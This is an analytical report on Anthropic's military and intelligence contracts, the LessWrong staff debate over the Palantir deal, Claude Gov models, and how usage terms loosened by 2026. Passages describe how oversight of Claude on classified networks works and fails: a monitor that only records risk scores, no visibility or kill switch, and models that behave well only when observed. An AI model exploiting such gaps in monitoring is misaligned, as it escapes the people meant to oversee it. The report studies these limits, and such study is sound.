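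The price of one dollar suggests that Anthropic wanted the customers more than immediate income. Agencies that adopt a product may pay more for it later, and approval for classified work may reassure cautious corporate buyers. The work could also earn political goodwill, which Anthropic needed after Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" and of trying to shape regulation to its own advantage.

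Anthropic also tried to improve its position by spending $3.1 million on lobbying in a year and hiring a former senior aide to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It appointed Chris Liddell, who had served in the first Trump White House, to its board. It explored an investment from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, but the firm declined.

Yet Anthropic kept opposing the administration on policies it cared about. Amodei compared allowing chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and the company promoted an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override such state laws. A company that cared only about favor in Washington would probably not have done this. Still, the defense work gave Amodei an answer when the administration attacked him. He began the CBS interview by describing Anthropic as "the most lean forward of all the AI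 companies" in working with the government and the military.

In The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, the journalist and former Google scientist Jack Poulson said that even Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon might be marketing, meant to appeal to Silicon Valley liberals and to let the company's employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles". The Philadelphia Inquirer also suggested that Amodei's stance might help the company recruit idealistic engineers.

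Poulson's stronger evidence is about timing. He obtained a leaked booklet that places Anthropic representatives at a closed workshop with senior CIA officials in 2023. Anthropic also dates its preparations for government work to that year, so it was seeking government customers well before Amodei published his essay on the entente strategy. The essay therefore does not prove why the company first sought the work, though it was not necessarily a pretext, since Amodei had connected AI with national security years earlier.

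The marketing theory is harder to assess. Almost nothing Anthropic does could count against it if a deal with the Pentagon is evidence of greed and a quarrel with the Pentagon is evidence of branding. A fairer test is whether the company gives up money or access when its stated principles require it. Its refusal of "all lawful uses" and its lost sales to Chinese-linked companies count in its favor. Dropping a restriction to win a contract would count against it, and the changes on cyber operations that Axios reported could be an example if improved reliability was not the real reason for them.

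### Different grounds for the two restrictions

Anthropic defended its two restrictions together in 2026, but Amodei gives different kinds of reasons for them. He calls mass surveillance of Americans "incompatible with democratic values", even where it is legal. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. His January essay also described recording conversations in public places on a massive scale, which he thought was probably constitutional. AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens, and more reliable AI would make this danger worse.

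He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because he considers current AI too unreliable to power them. In February 2026 he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he told CBS that Anthropic was "not categorically against" them. He said the company had offered to help the Pentagon develop and prototype them in a controlled setting, but that the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start. He considers the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had agreed to the use of Claude in missile defense.

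Besides reliability, he worries about who would control these weapons. He asked CBS viewers to imagine one person or a small group commanding an army of 10 million drones. Human soldiers are expected to use common sense, and he asked who could say no if there were none. Better models would not solve this problem. But he said it needed discussion and did not treat it as a reason to refuse permanently, since America's adversaries might one day have such a fleet. In June 2026 he suggested that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He proposed an outright ban only on using them domestically.

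Anthropic could therefore drop its restriction on autonomous weapons once it judged its models reliable and some system of oversight existed. Axios's source cited improved reliability as the reason for relaxing the rules on cyber operations. No improvement in Claude would give Anthropic a reason to drop the surveillance restriction, though Congress could make it unnecessary by outlawing such surveillance.

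Both restrictions also allow many uses of AI. The principle against mass surveillance protects Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The American Conservative complained that Anthropic seemed to have few red lines about the use of its products to kill non-Americans.

The reliability argument could apply to much more than autonomous weapons. When the Palantir deal became public, Futurism pointed out that chatbots were known for making up facts and leaking sensitive information, which would also matter in intelligence analysis. Amodei could answer that a human still makes the decision in those cases. That is a safeguard if the human has time to check the model's work, but a much weaker one if an officer receives recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

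Amodei told CBS that Anthropic had held its two red lines "from day one" and accepted 98 or 99 percent of the uses the Pentagon wanted. But in June 2024, Anthropic had said publicly that its restrictions on the design or use of weapons in general would still apply to government agencies. Employees who accepted the Palantir deal that November because of those published terms were agreeing to a narrower range of military work than Amodei was defending 15 months later.

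## How staff and the AI safety community argued over the deal in November 2024

Nearly all the public evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought of the Palantir deal at the time comes from one discussion on LessWrong. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, started it with a post in *evhub's Shortform*, his page for brief notes, and it drew about 20 replies. The thread is good evidence of which arguments people made and which went unanswered. But only two participants identified themselves as Anthropic employees, so it provides very little evidence of how many employees held each view.

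### Hubinger's defense of the deal

Someone asked Hubinger whether he supported the partnership and thought it reasonable. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had run his answer by the company before posting it, but said the views were his own. He wrote that Anthropic had been "extremely forthright about this internally" and that the deal had not surprised him at all.

He thought the deal was good. He believed that anyone who took catastrophic risks from AI seriously had to engage with the US government, and that trying to block it from using AI was "not a viable strategy". He accepted that some lines deserved very careful thought before anyone crossed them, but did not say which. Using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine" to him.

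Hubinger also warned against what he called "Everything-Bagel AI Safety". He borrowed the image from an essay by New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who complained that liberal governments attach so many worthy goals to each project that they struggle to finish any. Hubinger feared that the AI safety community would make a similar mistake if it insisted not only on preventing catastrophe but also on ruling out every way a government might misuse a model.

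Hubinger's support carries some weight because of his job. He was on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and he wrote in a later post that one of the team's core responsibilities was to find places where the company might be making a mistake on safety.

His comment about forthrightness is harder to interpret. It suggests that at least one safety researcher knew about the deal before the public did, but it doesn't show whether management had asked employees for their opinions, whether anyone objected, or whether other teams had heard as much as he had. His disclosure also suggests why the public record might lean toward approval. An employee who thought the deal was a mistake would have had to show their criticism to the company or publish it without asking, and both are less comfortable than clearing a favorable post.

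### Whether a refusal would have changed anything

Hubinger's argument about engagement combines two activities that a company can keep separate. One is testing models with the government and warning officials about dangers, and the other is selling the government a product. Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy in 2024 let it engage with officials on dangerous capabilities without supplying military analysts. Selling might have brought more influence, as Amodei hoped, but Hubinger did not argue this, and nobody in the thread pressed him on it.

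Anthropic could not have stopped the government from using AI by refusing alone. Only one commenter, Tao Lin, questioned whether blocking government use was really impossible. Lin thought the deal was probably good, but said that bureaucracy stalls many military projects and that established contractors might win exclusive deals that would delay military AI by two years or more. Lin added, apparently as a joke, that building in California was bad for members of Congress and that it was better to build in all 50 states, as the rocket company United Launch Alliance does.

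Such a delay would appeal to people who think the world needs more time to make AI safe. But Lin did not argue that slower military adoption would slow progress on the most capable models. AI companies were building those models mainly for commercial customers and would presumably have continued anyway.

Another commenter thought that opponents were comparing the deal with a world in which the government had no language models. They considered it far more likely that the government would develop its own on the computing clusters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Someone replied, without getting an answer, that this might be preferable because the NSA would not sell its model to countries such as Saudi Arabia and could more easily stop its staff from leaving and taking their knowledge to other companies. They added that most people in San Francisco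 regarded working for the NSA as morally grey at best, and that in this scenario Anthropic would not be telling everyone that such work was acceptable.

Both commenters overlooked a likelier alternative, in which the agencies bought a model from one of Anthropic's competitors. Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal* reported that Palantir had been making deals with other AI developers to host their products in cloud environments approved for classified information. An agency that could not get Claude might soon have had a competing model in the same Palantir software. If so, refusing the deal would not have kept language models out of intelligence work, and Anthropic's agreement was not what prevented an NSA model. Its decision mainly affected whose restrictions applied to the work and whether a company known for caution would be associated with it.

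One commenter thought the deal might benefit safety by giving Anthropic experience running its models in high-security environments. That experience could be valuable, since safety researchers want AI companies to be able to protect powerful models from theft. It is less clear how much Anthropic would learn, because Palantir and AWS supplied the secure systems.

### Which harms AI safety should cover

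Klein's complaint is about the burden of adding goals to a project. It applies less well to the Palantir deal than Hubinger suggested, because declining a customer would have taken no effort from Anthropic's safety researchers, while accepting the customer meant that someone had to write exceptions to the usage policy and judge which agencies qualified. Hubinger's point is more persuasive as a claim about priorities. He thought that misuse by the government was a much smaller problem than AI catastrophe and should not determine how a company worried about catastrophe treats the government.

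A self-described "common critic of Anthropic" agreed with much of this. The critic did not think that much of the risk from AI came from military technology or intelligence analysis, and considered it basically fine for the company to engage on defense. But the critic worried that working with the Pentagon might harm Anthropic's "epistemics", meaning its ability to think clearly and honestly about its own situation, and might make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company accountable. Nobody took up this concern, although it follows quite directly from the deal. Officials have a reason to go easy on a company whose product they rely on, and the company cannot fully explain classified work to the public.

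Another commenter replied that military work probably did increase the risk somewhat. This person saw only about a 15 percent chance that refining existing methods would be enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. But in that case, the commenter reasoned, things would go well mainly because training shapes how powerful models behave, and training aimed more at lethality and defeating opponents would leave more room for the result to go wrong. The commenter therefore expected "more killing people-type problems from models trained to kill people" unless someone could give a decent reason to think otherwise, which nobody in the thread tried to do.

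This argument depends on how a model is trained, and the companies had not announced any special training. The agencies were getting models that Anthropic also sold to businesses, and using them to summarize secret reports would not change their training. The argument would apply much more directly to a model trained for military customers, so it became more relevant in 2025, when Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security work.

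In another reply to the critic, a commenter wrote that some autonomous weapons could make it easier for humans to lose control of AI or for someone to stage a coup, but that improving American security was also good, so the net effect was unclear. The commenter considered such weapons very far from the deal Anthropic had announced, and guessed that the company's published restrictions on weapons were too strict. So not everyone who feared an AI catastrophe wanted the company to keep its distance from the military.

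The harshest moral objection came from a commenter who warned that anyone involved in the project might end up with "the blood of millions of people" on their hands. The commenter argued that Anthropic would wear down San Francisco's moral inhibitions against building such tools, and that the city's companies would eventually sell the best surveillance technology to dictators. As precedents, they cited Facebook's role in the Myanmar genocide and executions in Saudi Arabia over social media posts that the authorities had found with software by Western developers. The commenter conceded that extinction might matter more than genocide, but warned employees that they would have to live with what they had done and might lose the motivation to work on extinction risk.

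No one replied to this either. The claim about inhibitions is plausible, since other engineers may feel freer to accept such work once a company with Anthropic's reputation has done so. But it is hard to test, because Palantir, Meta and OpenAI were making the same work more acceptable in the same period. Two people expressed similar unease in shorter comments. One drew the line at this deal because it put too much power within reach of bad actors. The other had little trouble with the US military but disliked the connection to Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder.

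A commenter defended Hubinger's priorities more carefully in the later thread on evhub's Shortform, where Hubinger asked what Anthropic should do differently. The commenter argued that companies like Anthropic should give accidents much more priority than misuse, because everyone can agree that human extinction would be bad, while preventing misuse usually means taking sides in conflicts where one party's gain is another's loss. The commenter also thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all existed largely because their founders feared that someone else would build artificial general intelligence first and impose their values on the world, and that this kind of fear was a major reason why developers might race recklessly toward disaster.

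This supports Hubinger's view that a safety-focused company need not prevent every misuse. But it undermines Amodei's main reason for supplying the Pentagon, because helping democracies stay ahead of autocracies means taking a side. Amodei could respond that a world dominated by an AI-equipped autocracy would be a catastrophe. But then mass surveillance by a democratic government could be one too, as he later came close to acknowledging, and government misuse would be a central problem of AI safety rather than an additional concern.

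### What the published terms could guarantee

Hubinger had described the partnership as using Claude for intelligence analysis. A commenter objected that nothing in the announcement limited it to that. This was correct, since the companies had also offered Claude to defense agencies. The commenter added that US agencies also run disinformation campaigns, such as one against vaccines in the Philippines. Nothing public suggested that the agencies could not use Claude for another. If Anthropic had obtained promises against such use, the commenter wanted it to publish them and explain how it would enforce them.

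The second employee had confirmed internally that the June 2024 terms still applied to the Palantir partnership, and wrote in reply that doing so "felt personally important". The employee quoted those terms, including the ban on disinformation campaigns, and pointed out that Anthropic had published them months earlier.

That directly answered the question about disinformation, at least as far as the published rules went. It also qualifies Hubinger's account of the company's openness, because although Anthropic may well have told its staff about the deal in advance, at least one employee still felt the need to ask whether the company's public rules covered it. The employee did not claim to have read the contract.

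The reply to the employee was the longest criticism in the thread, and much of it concerned enforcement. The commenter wrote that American law already restricted spying on Americans, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had shown that the agencies did not respect those limits. The commenter added that US agencies had run disinformation campaigns on Facebook even though its rules forbade them. If every use of Claude was classified and Anthropic's employees could not check any of it, the commenter saw no good reason to expect a contract to stop an agency from a forbidden use it considered important. The commenter suggested that a few Anthropic employees should be able to review how the agencies used the models.

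The contract could still have some effect, although the objection is right that Anthropic cannot monitor Claude on an air-gapped network. Agencies have lawyers, and many officials would rather avoid a clear breach even if nobody outside could detect it. Government lawyers had relied on generous readings of the law to approve some of the programs that Snowden exposed, so vague wording may have been as great a danger as outright disregard for the rules. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders fought hard to replace the restrictions with "all lawful uses", which suggests that the Pentagon could not simply ignore the existing terms.

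The proposal for employee reviewers would have needed the agencies' consent and staff with security clearances. Neither Anthropic employee responded to it. Without independent review, outsiders had to rely on the companies' assurances. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026) reported one from Karp, who denied that anyone had expected the products to be used for domestic surveillance. Palantir sold the software, so Karp may have been in a position to know, but he also had an obvious interest in reassuring people.

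The commenter also complained that Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis only as an example of an exception. The commenter called this a carefully worded non-denial because it did not rule out other exceptions, including one for disinformation. If intelligence analysis really was the only exception, the commenter argued, Anthropic could easily have promised to publish any later ones. The commenter suspected that only a tiny number of employees had seen the contracts, and that secrecy rules might prevent them from telling their colleagues what was in them.

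The commenter then argued that Anthropic's staff, who think professionally about how to make powerful systems do what people want, could have treated the exceptions as a test of that skill. Judged that way, the commenter thought, the policy was "a complete failure", because nothing in it made the exceptions public or ensured that agencies followed the rules. The comparison is a little unfair, since an agency is subject to laws and elected officials in ways that an AI model is not. Still, alignment researchers are reluctant to trust a model just because it behaves well under observation, and Anthropic was trusting its government customers in settings it could not observe at all.

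The second employee did not reply, and Hubinger did not join this part of the discussion. In the later thread, someone again asked the company to publish a list of every exception and to write contracts that would let it verify compliance in classified programs. Hubinger had said at the start of that thread that he would read every response but probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private, and he did not comment on the proposal there. The concern about wording proved justified, because by January 2026 the policy that applied to the Pentagon also permitted offensive cyber operations.

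Another commenter argued that no one should read a usage policy as a commitment. This person thought it reasonable to expect Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became highly profitable, and said that doing so would not break a promise, whereas going back on some of the company's other statements would. The first part of this forecast has held up fairly well, since by February 2026, on Amodei's account, Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons. But profit does not explain the company's conduct very well, because in the same dispute it risked its defense business to keep the two restrictions. The prediction is more defensible in suggesting that Anthropic would treat its weapons rules as revisable, and employees who relied on the June terms had little protection against that.

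### The charge of convenient belief

Stephen Fowler questioned how Hubinger had reached his opinion. He wrote that Hubinger's explanation seemed "overly convenient" and that Hubinger had responded to evidence against Anthropic by adopting beliefs that happened not to put his job at risk. Fowler asked how much time Hubinger had spent analyzing the effects of US intelligence work before deciding that using Claude for it was fine, and what future events would convince him that the partnership had been a mistake.

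In Fowler's example of such an event, American analysts use Claude to search social media and mobile phone data for people sympathetic to unions, and the United States gives the resulting list to a friendly dictator. The dictator then tortures and kills tens of thousands of union activists and their families. Fowler later added that his opening sentences had been too confrontational, but he still thought the questions deserved an answer because Hubinger was a respected researcher whose views would influence many people.

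An agency could do everything in Fowler's example without obviously violating the June terms. The targets are foreigners, the analysts are doing foreign intelligence work, and Claude neither designs nor uses a weapon. Whether the work was "legally authorized" would depend on American law and on how much the analysts knew about the dictator's plans. Hubinger defended intelligence analysis on the assumption that it was relatively harmless, but Fowler's example shows how such analysis could contribute to an atrocity even if every party respected the contract.

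Ben Pace, another commenter, thought Fowler was asking too much. He wrote that it was good on balance for staff at "companies risking human extinction" to discuss criticism at all, and that demanding more work from Hubinger was slightly unhelpful. He also found it odd that Fowler had chosen this issue, since Anthropic's leaders had almost never publicly debated critics such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about whether the company should be building potentially deadly systems at all. Pace therefore did not expect a rigorous public defense of "far less risky behavior like working with the US military".

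Pace's comments were much more hostile to Anthropic than Fowler's. He considered it an atrocity to add another competitor to what he called a suicide race. As an example of the company's low standards, he cited an essay by Sam Bowman, one of its senior safety researchers, which described staying close to the frontier of AI as perhaps Anthropic's top priority. Pace complained that the essay neither defended this policy nor mentioned that it was making Bowman very wealthy. To someone with Pace's views, the Palantir deal was a minor wrong compared with joining the race. This probably helps explain why the deal caused so little uproar in the AI safety community. Some members who distrusted Anthropic had a much larger complaint, and those who trusted it could see the deal as a sensible way to engage with the government.

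Fowler agreed that it was useful for employees to speak. He said he did not expect a high standard from Anthropic when it defended itself, but he did expect one from LessWrong, whose readers seemed quite receptive to Hubinger's opinion. He also conceded that he had not considered that Hubinger might have to run any reply by Anthropic first. Pace explained that the question about time had sounded like a demand for 200 hours of thought where Hubinger might have spent 20. The exchange ended there, and Hubinger answered neither question.

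Fowler's suspicion does not refute anything Hubinger wrote, since someone with a stake in the matter can still be right. But it is a good reason to want people with less at stake to check the arguments. Some of that happened in the thread, where the self-described critic of Anthropic, who had no evident reason to protect the company, agreed with Hubinger on the main point.

Fowler may also have understated the incentive by mentioning only Hubinger's job. According to comments in the later thread on evhub's Shortform, employees who had joined Anthropic before about the middle of 2024 could donate up to half their equity and have the company match it three to one. Neel Nanda, who counted the match as part of his own compensation, calculated that it made his equity worth two and a half times as much. Someone with $1 million in shares could donate $500,000 and have Anthropic add $1.5 million,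 for a total of $2.5 million including the half they kept. An employee who planned to give most of the money away therefore had a larger stake in the company's success than one who planned to keep it.

LessWrong readers can vote on comments, and the scores roughly show how the community reacted. Fowler's first comment had a net score of zero. Anders Lindström's comment, which asked why anyone needed to "whitewash" a government's entirely predictable interest in such a powerful information tool, scored minus eight. Both comments were confrontational, so readers may have been reacting to the tone as much as to the position.

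### Criticism beyond LessWrong

The deal drew very little attention on the Effective Altruism Forum, even though Anthropic had many ties to the movement. Someone posted a news article about it, and the post received a score of 28 and one comment.

The commenter said that militaries were already using AI to generate and analyze targets faster than people could, apparently without much oversight. The commenter thought most requests to Claude would probably be ordinary, but that Anthropic could not guarantee this with a policy, particularly on Amazon hardware that it did not control and could not inspect. Anthropic planned to consider how cooperative an agency was, but the commenter dismissed this as lip service until the company had a proven way of doing it. The commenter thought Anthropic had revealed that AI safety meant trying to prevent only "unintended harm", and feared what this implied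 for the rest of the industry.

That last charge is partly right. Anthropic did try to prevent plenty of intended harm by prohibiting customers from designing weapons or running disinformation campaigns. But the June exceptions assumed that some governments may legitimately do things Anthropic forbids everyone else to do. An intelligence agency that uses Claude to find people its government wants to capture or kill intends to harm them, and if the model works as designed, Anthropic's fears about losing control of AI give the company no reason to object.

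A single comment is weak evidence that the movement approved. People often read a shared news article without replying, and many Effective Altruism Forum members also use LessWrong, where the longer discussion took place. Another writer on the forum later complained that Anthropic had shifted toward selling models to Amazon and the military while 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization linked to effective altruism, kept recommending it to talented engineers. The writer had seen people on LessWrong raise concerns about the company, but mostly in side conversations.

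Journalists tended to see a contradiction between the deal and Anthropic's image. Futurism wrote that the alliance was at odds with the company's claim to put safety first, and asked whether Anthropic was just after money as it sought a valuation of up to $40 billion. It also reported that earlier in 2024 Palantir had won a $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. Commenters in the LessWrong thread argued mostly about intelligence analysis in general. None of them mentioned Maven, although it was one of Palantir's main military products and turned such analysis into possible targets.

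A month before the deal, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) criticized the habit of treating intelligence analysis as separate from attacks in *Mind the Gap*. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Meredith Whittaker worked at the messaging service Signal. They argued that policymakers had concentrated on the hypothetical danger that AI would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while militaries were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). As that grouping implies, intelligence analysis can be an early step toward an attack.

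Khlaaf and colleagues cited Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems used in Gaza that they said had facilitated a significant civilian death toll through unreliable use of personal data. None of the three was a general-purpose foundation model like Claude, but the paper presented them as a precedent for what could happen if militaries relied on error-prone predictions from commercial models. The comparison is suggestive but limited. A system that produces lists of people to attack is more dangerous than one that summarizes documents for an analyst, and the paper came too early to examine how agencies would use Claude.

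The rest of their case concerned security. Developers train commercial models on personal information from websites and data brokers, and attackers can extract some of it by asking a model carefully chosen questions, even without a copy of the model. An adversary could therefore use widely available models to help find and track people. Militaries that adopt such models also inherit their weaknesses, which gives an enemy new ways to attack connected systems. An air-gapped network would make it much harder to question Claude directly, but it would not remove a flaw that someone had introduced during training. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that it might be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. The Palantir deal, announced the following month, made a commercial model available for classified government use.

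Their criticism also applies to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 2 limit on the models that agencies could use. A model could stay within that limit and still misidentify which person in an intercepted message was a fighter. For an analyst's work, that error could matter more than whether the model could explain how to make a pathogen.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, has a more basic objection to effective altruism, whose beliefs many of Anthropic's early staff shared. She has called it "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". In 2026, critics of the AI industry quoted her in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 to argue that nobody should glorify Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon. They objected that people in the movement were preoccupied with matters such as the welfare of AI models. Gebru was describing effective altruism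 as a whole, not the Palantir deal, and her label is too sweeping to explain why particular employees accepted the deal. Her criticism differs from the complaint that Anthropic had betrayed its principles, because if the movement's priorities were wrong from the beginning, employees could have supported the deal while remaining faithful to them.

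## Claude Gov and direct defense contracts in 2025

The Claude models that agencies received in November 2024 were the ones Anthropic sold to businesses. In 2025 the company began training models specifically for national security customers, signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and let military users do more with Claude than it had the year before. Much of what outsiders know about that year comes from an August 2026 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor. The order lists facts that neither side disputed. Many rest on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government had strong reason to challenge any that were wrong.

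### A model for classified work

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025, through software from the company's partners. Anthropic announced the models three months later in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), when agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who had led Anthropic's public-sector business since early that year, described them in Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) as "custom-built" using feedback from the agencies.

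Claude Gov models differ from commercial ones mainly in that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". If a member of the public gives a chatbot a document marked "secret", it has probably been leaked, which is some reason to make commercial models cautious. On a classified network such markings are normal. Anthropic added in its 2026 complaint that Claude Gov was also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. The company had also trained the models to better understand defense documents, cybersecurity data and certain foreign languages.

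The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial model its staff were using refused some of their prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but CDC staff routinely ask questions about dangerous pathogens that would be suspicious coming from most other people. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

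Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but its announcement contained no results. The claim is hard to interpret because safety tests often check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and a model trained to refuse less ought to score differently on some of them. Anthropic must have decided which refusals a cleared analyst could do without, but it did not publish those decisions or the models' AI Safety Level. The 2024 exceptions had covered only models at level 2, and Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether that limit still applied.

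A commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried that training a model for lethality might worsen its behavior in general, and Claude Gov made that worry less hypothetical. Still, the changes Anthropic described would mostly help a model read secret documents without refusing, which is very different from training it to kill. In July the company agreed to build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, meaning finished models given additional training on a narrower set of examples. This could have gone further than Claude Gov, but whether it posed the danger the commenter had in mind would depend on the examples, since Pentagon data includes both maintenance records and plans for air strikes.

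Claude Gov also required more work from Anthropic's own staff. In 2024, Palantir and AWS had supplied the secure systems for an existing product. For Claude Gov, Anthropic employees had to gather the agencies' feedback, then train and test a custom model. The company has not said how many employees took part or whether any asked not to.

### Approvals and contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The approval covered Impact Levels 4 and 5 and the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. Claude had already been handling secret data for seven months under the accreditation of Palantir's environment. The new approval mattered for the unclassified systems officials use for everyday work.

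The agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office followed in July. It was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, which lets the Pentagon pay for experimental technology outside most of its usual purchasing rules. Anthropic would first help the Pentagon find the tasks where AI could be most useful, then build prototypes for them. According to the company's complaint, the work was eventually supposed to produce an AI service designed for the Pentagon alone. Users on classified networks still got Claude through Palantir.

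Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. Anthropic had an advantage over them because its models were already running on classified systems. It says that during the planning work, the Pentagon judged Claude the best choice for some of the proposals. The money was minor relative to Anthropic's annual revenue, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put at $14 billion by the following February. The full $200 million, spread evenly over two years, would have been less than one percent of that each year.

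A week before it announced the agreement, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. Livermore is one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence first among the research that Claude would support, ahead of energy security and materials science. Its 2024 exceptions had left the ban on designing weapons in place, but Anthropic did not explain in its July announcement about Livermore how that ban applied at a weapons laboratory, where the same scientist might work on both deterrence and materials.

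In August Anthropic and the GSA agreed on an offer to all three branches of the federal government. The court's order identifies the product as Claude Gov, but Anthropic had said in June that only people working in classified environments could use those models, so the product may have been Claude for Government, which the Department of Veterans Affairs was using. Anthropic also created a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August, whose members included former senators and former senior defense and intelligence officials. The council could as easily help the company win customers as warn it about harmful uses of its models.

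The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets the Pentagon's contractors, also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified work, but its employees still need individual clearances. The court gave no date for the decision. Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023, so the vetting is unlikely to have finished before the middle of 2024, and it had finished by February 2026. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in force when the agency made its decision, and the court cited this as evidence that the Pentagon had not regarded them as a security risk.

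The clearances removed one obstacle to the LessWrong proposal to have a few Anthropic employees review how agencies used Claude. The agencies would still have had to consent, and nothing public indicates that Anthropic asked them or that they agreed.

### What Anthropic can see, change or switch off

Training was the only one of commercial Claude's three layers of protection to reach the Pentagon more or less intact, though Anthropic had adjusted it to produce fewer refusals. Training makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions, and its effects stay in the model wherever it runs.

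The second layer is software that monitors how people use the model. In the commercial version, it detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block a prompt or affect the model's answer. An agency's own inspectors might find the record useful if they could see it, but the court did not identify who has access.

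The usage policy is the third layer, and the court called it "a purely contractual limit". If an officer asked Claude to sort millions of Americans' phone records by political sympathy, the request would break Anthropic's rules, but Claude would answer unless its training led it to refuse. The monitor might record a high score, but Anthropic would not learn of the request unless someone told it. Even then, the company could only complain, threaten to end the contract or go to court.

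Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it could not open, alter or shut down the copy. The copy also stayed the same, because Claude models are not updated like ordinary software. To change one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it is used. They compare its answers to realistic work prompts with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. If it tried to enforce its policy by training the next model to refuse more, the testers would probably notice, and the Pentagon could keep the old one.

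Armed forces have good reasons to want this arrangement, since a supplier that could read their prompts or disable their software would be an obvious target for foreign spies. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of posing this danger. According to an April Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Anthropic told an appeals court in a filing that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Axios' *Anthropic* reported from the same filing that the company had no visibility into the model's use and no "kill switch". Anthropic's best defense against the accusation was therefore that it had very little power to enforce its own rules.

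Two months earlier, people close to the company had given a different impression. After reports that the military had used Claude in a raid in Venezuela, Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it complied with the policy. A source in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) also said the company was confident that the military had complied in every case.

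These statements may be partly compatible. The court found that Anthropic lacked "direct visibility", but Anthropic might still have learned about the use of its models from Palantir in their regular check-ins, and a spokesperson told Fox News that it worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. But a company that relies on its partners' reports knows only what they choose to tell it, and the agency may limit what they can say. Anthropic had an interest in appearing well informed in February and powerless in April. The later account is more reliable because Anthropic gave it to a court and the government did not disprove it, though it would have gained from doing so.

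Anthropic's own observations therefore could not justify confidence that customers had complied "in all cases." Scientific American raised the related possibility that nobody at the company could say exactly where Claude's analysis ended and targeting began.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael presented this as a demand for a say in military operations, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. If Anthropic was trying to regain some control this way, the proposal would still have depended on officers choosing to call, because the company could not block a request.

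### How the policy had loosened by January 2026

The contract was nearly the only limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude, so its wording mattered, and that wording had changed. The table compares what Anthropic published in June 2024 with what the court later established about the policy the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026.

| Use of Claude | Published terms, June 2024 | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
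|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign intelligence | Allowed for selected agencies | Allowed |
| Collecting intelligence | No exception announced | Certain kinds allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations banned | Offensive operations allowed |
| Surveillance of Americans | Domestic surveillance banned | Mass surveillance banned |
| Weapons | Design and use banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; other limits not public |
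| Disinformation and censorship | Banned | Not public |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much changed, because the 2024 terms were a public summary for all agencies and the 2026 terms come from a policy written for the Pentagon. Anthropic may also have kept other bans in the areas left blank. Axios's source said in February 2026 that the existing policy still had restrictions beyond the two in dispute, but did not name them.

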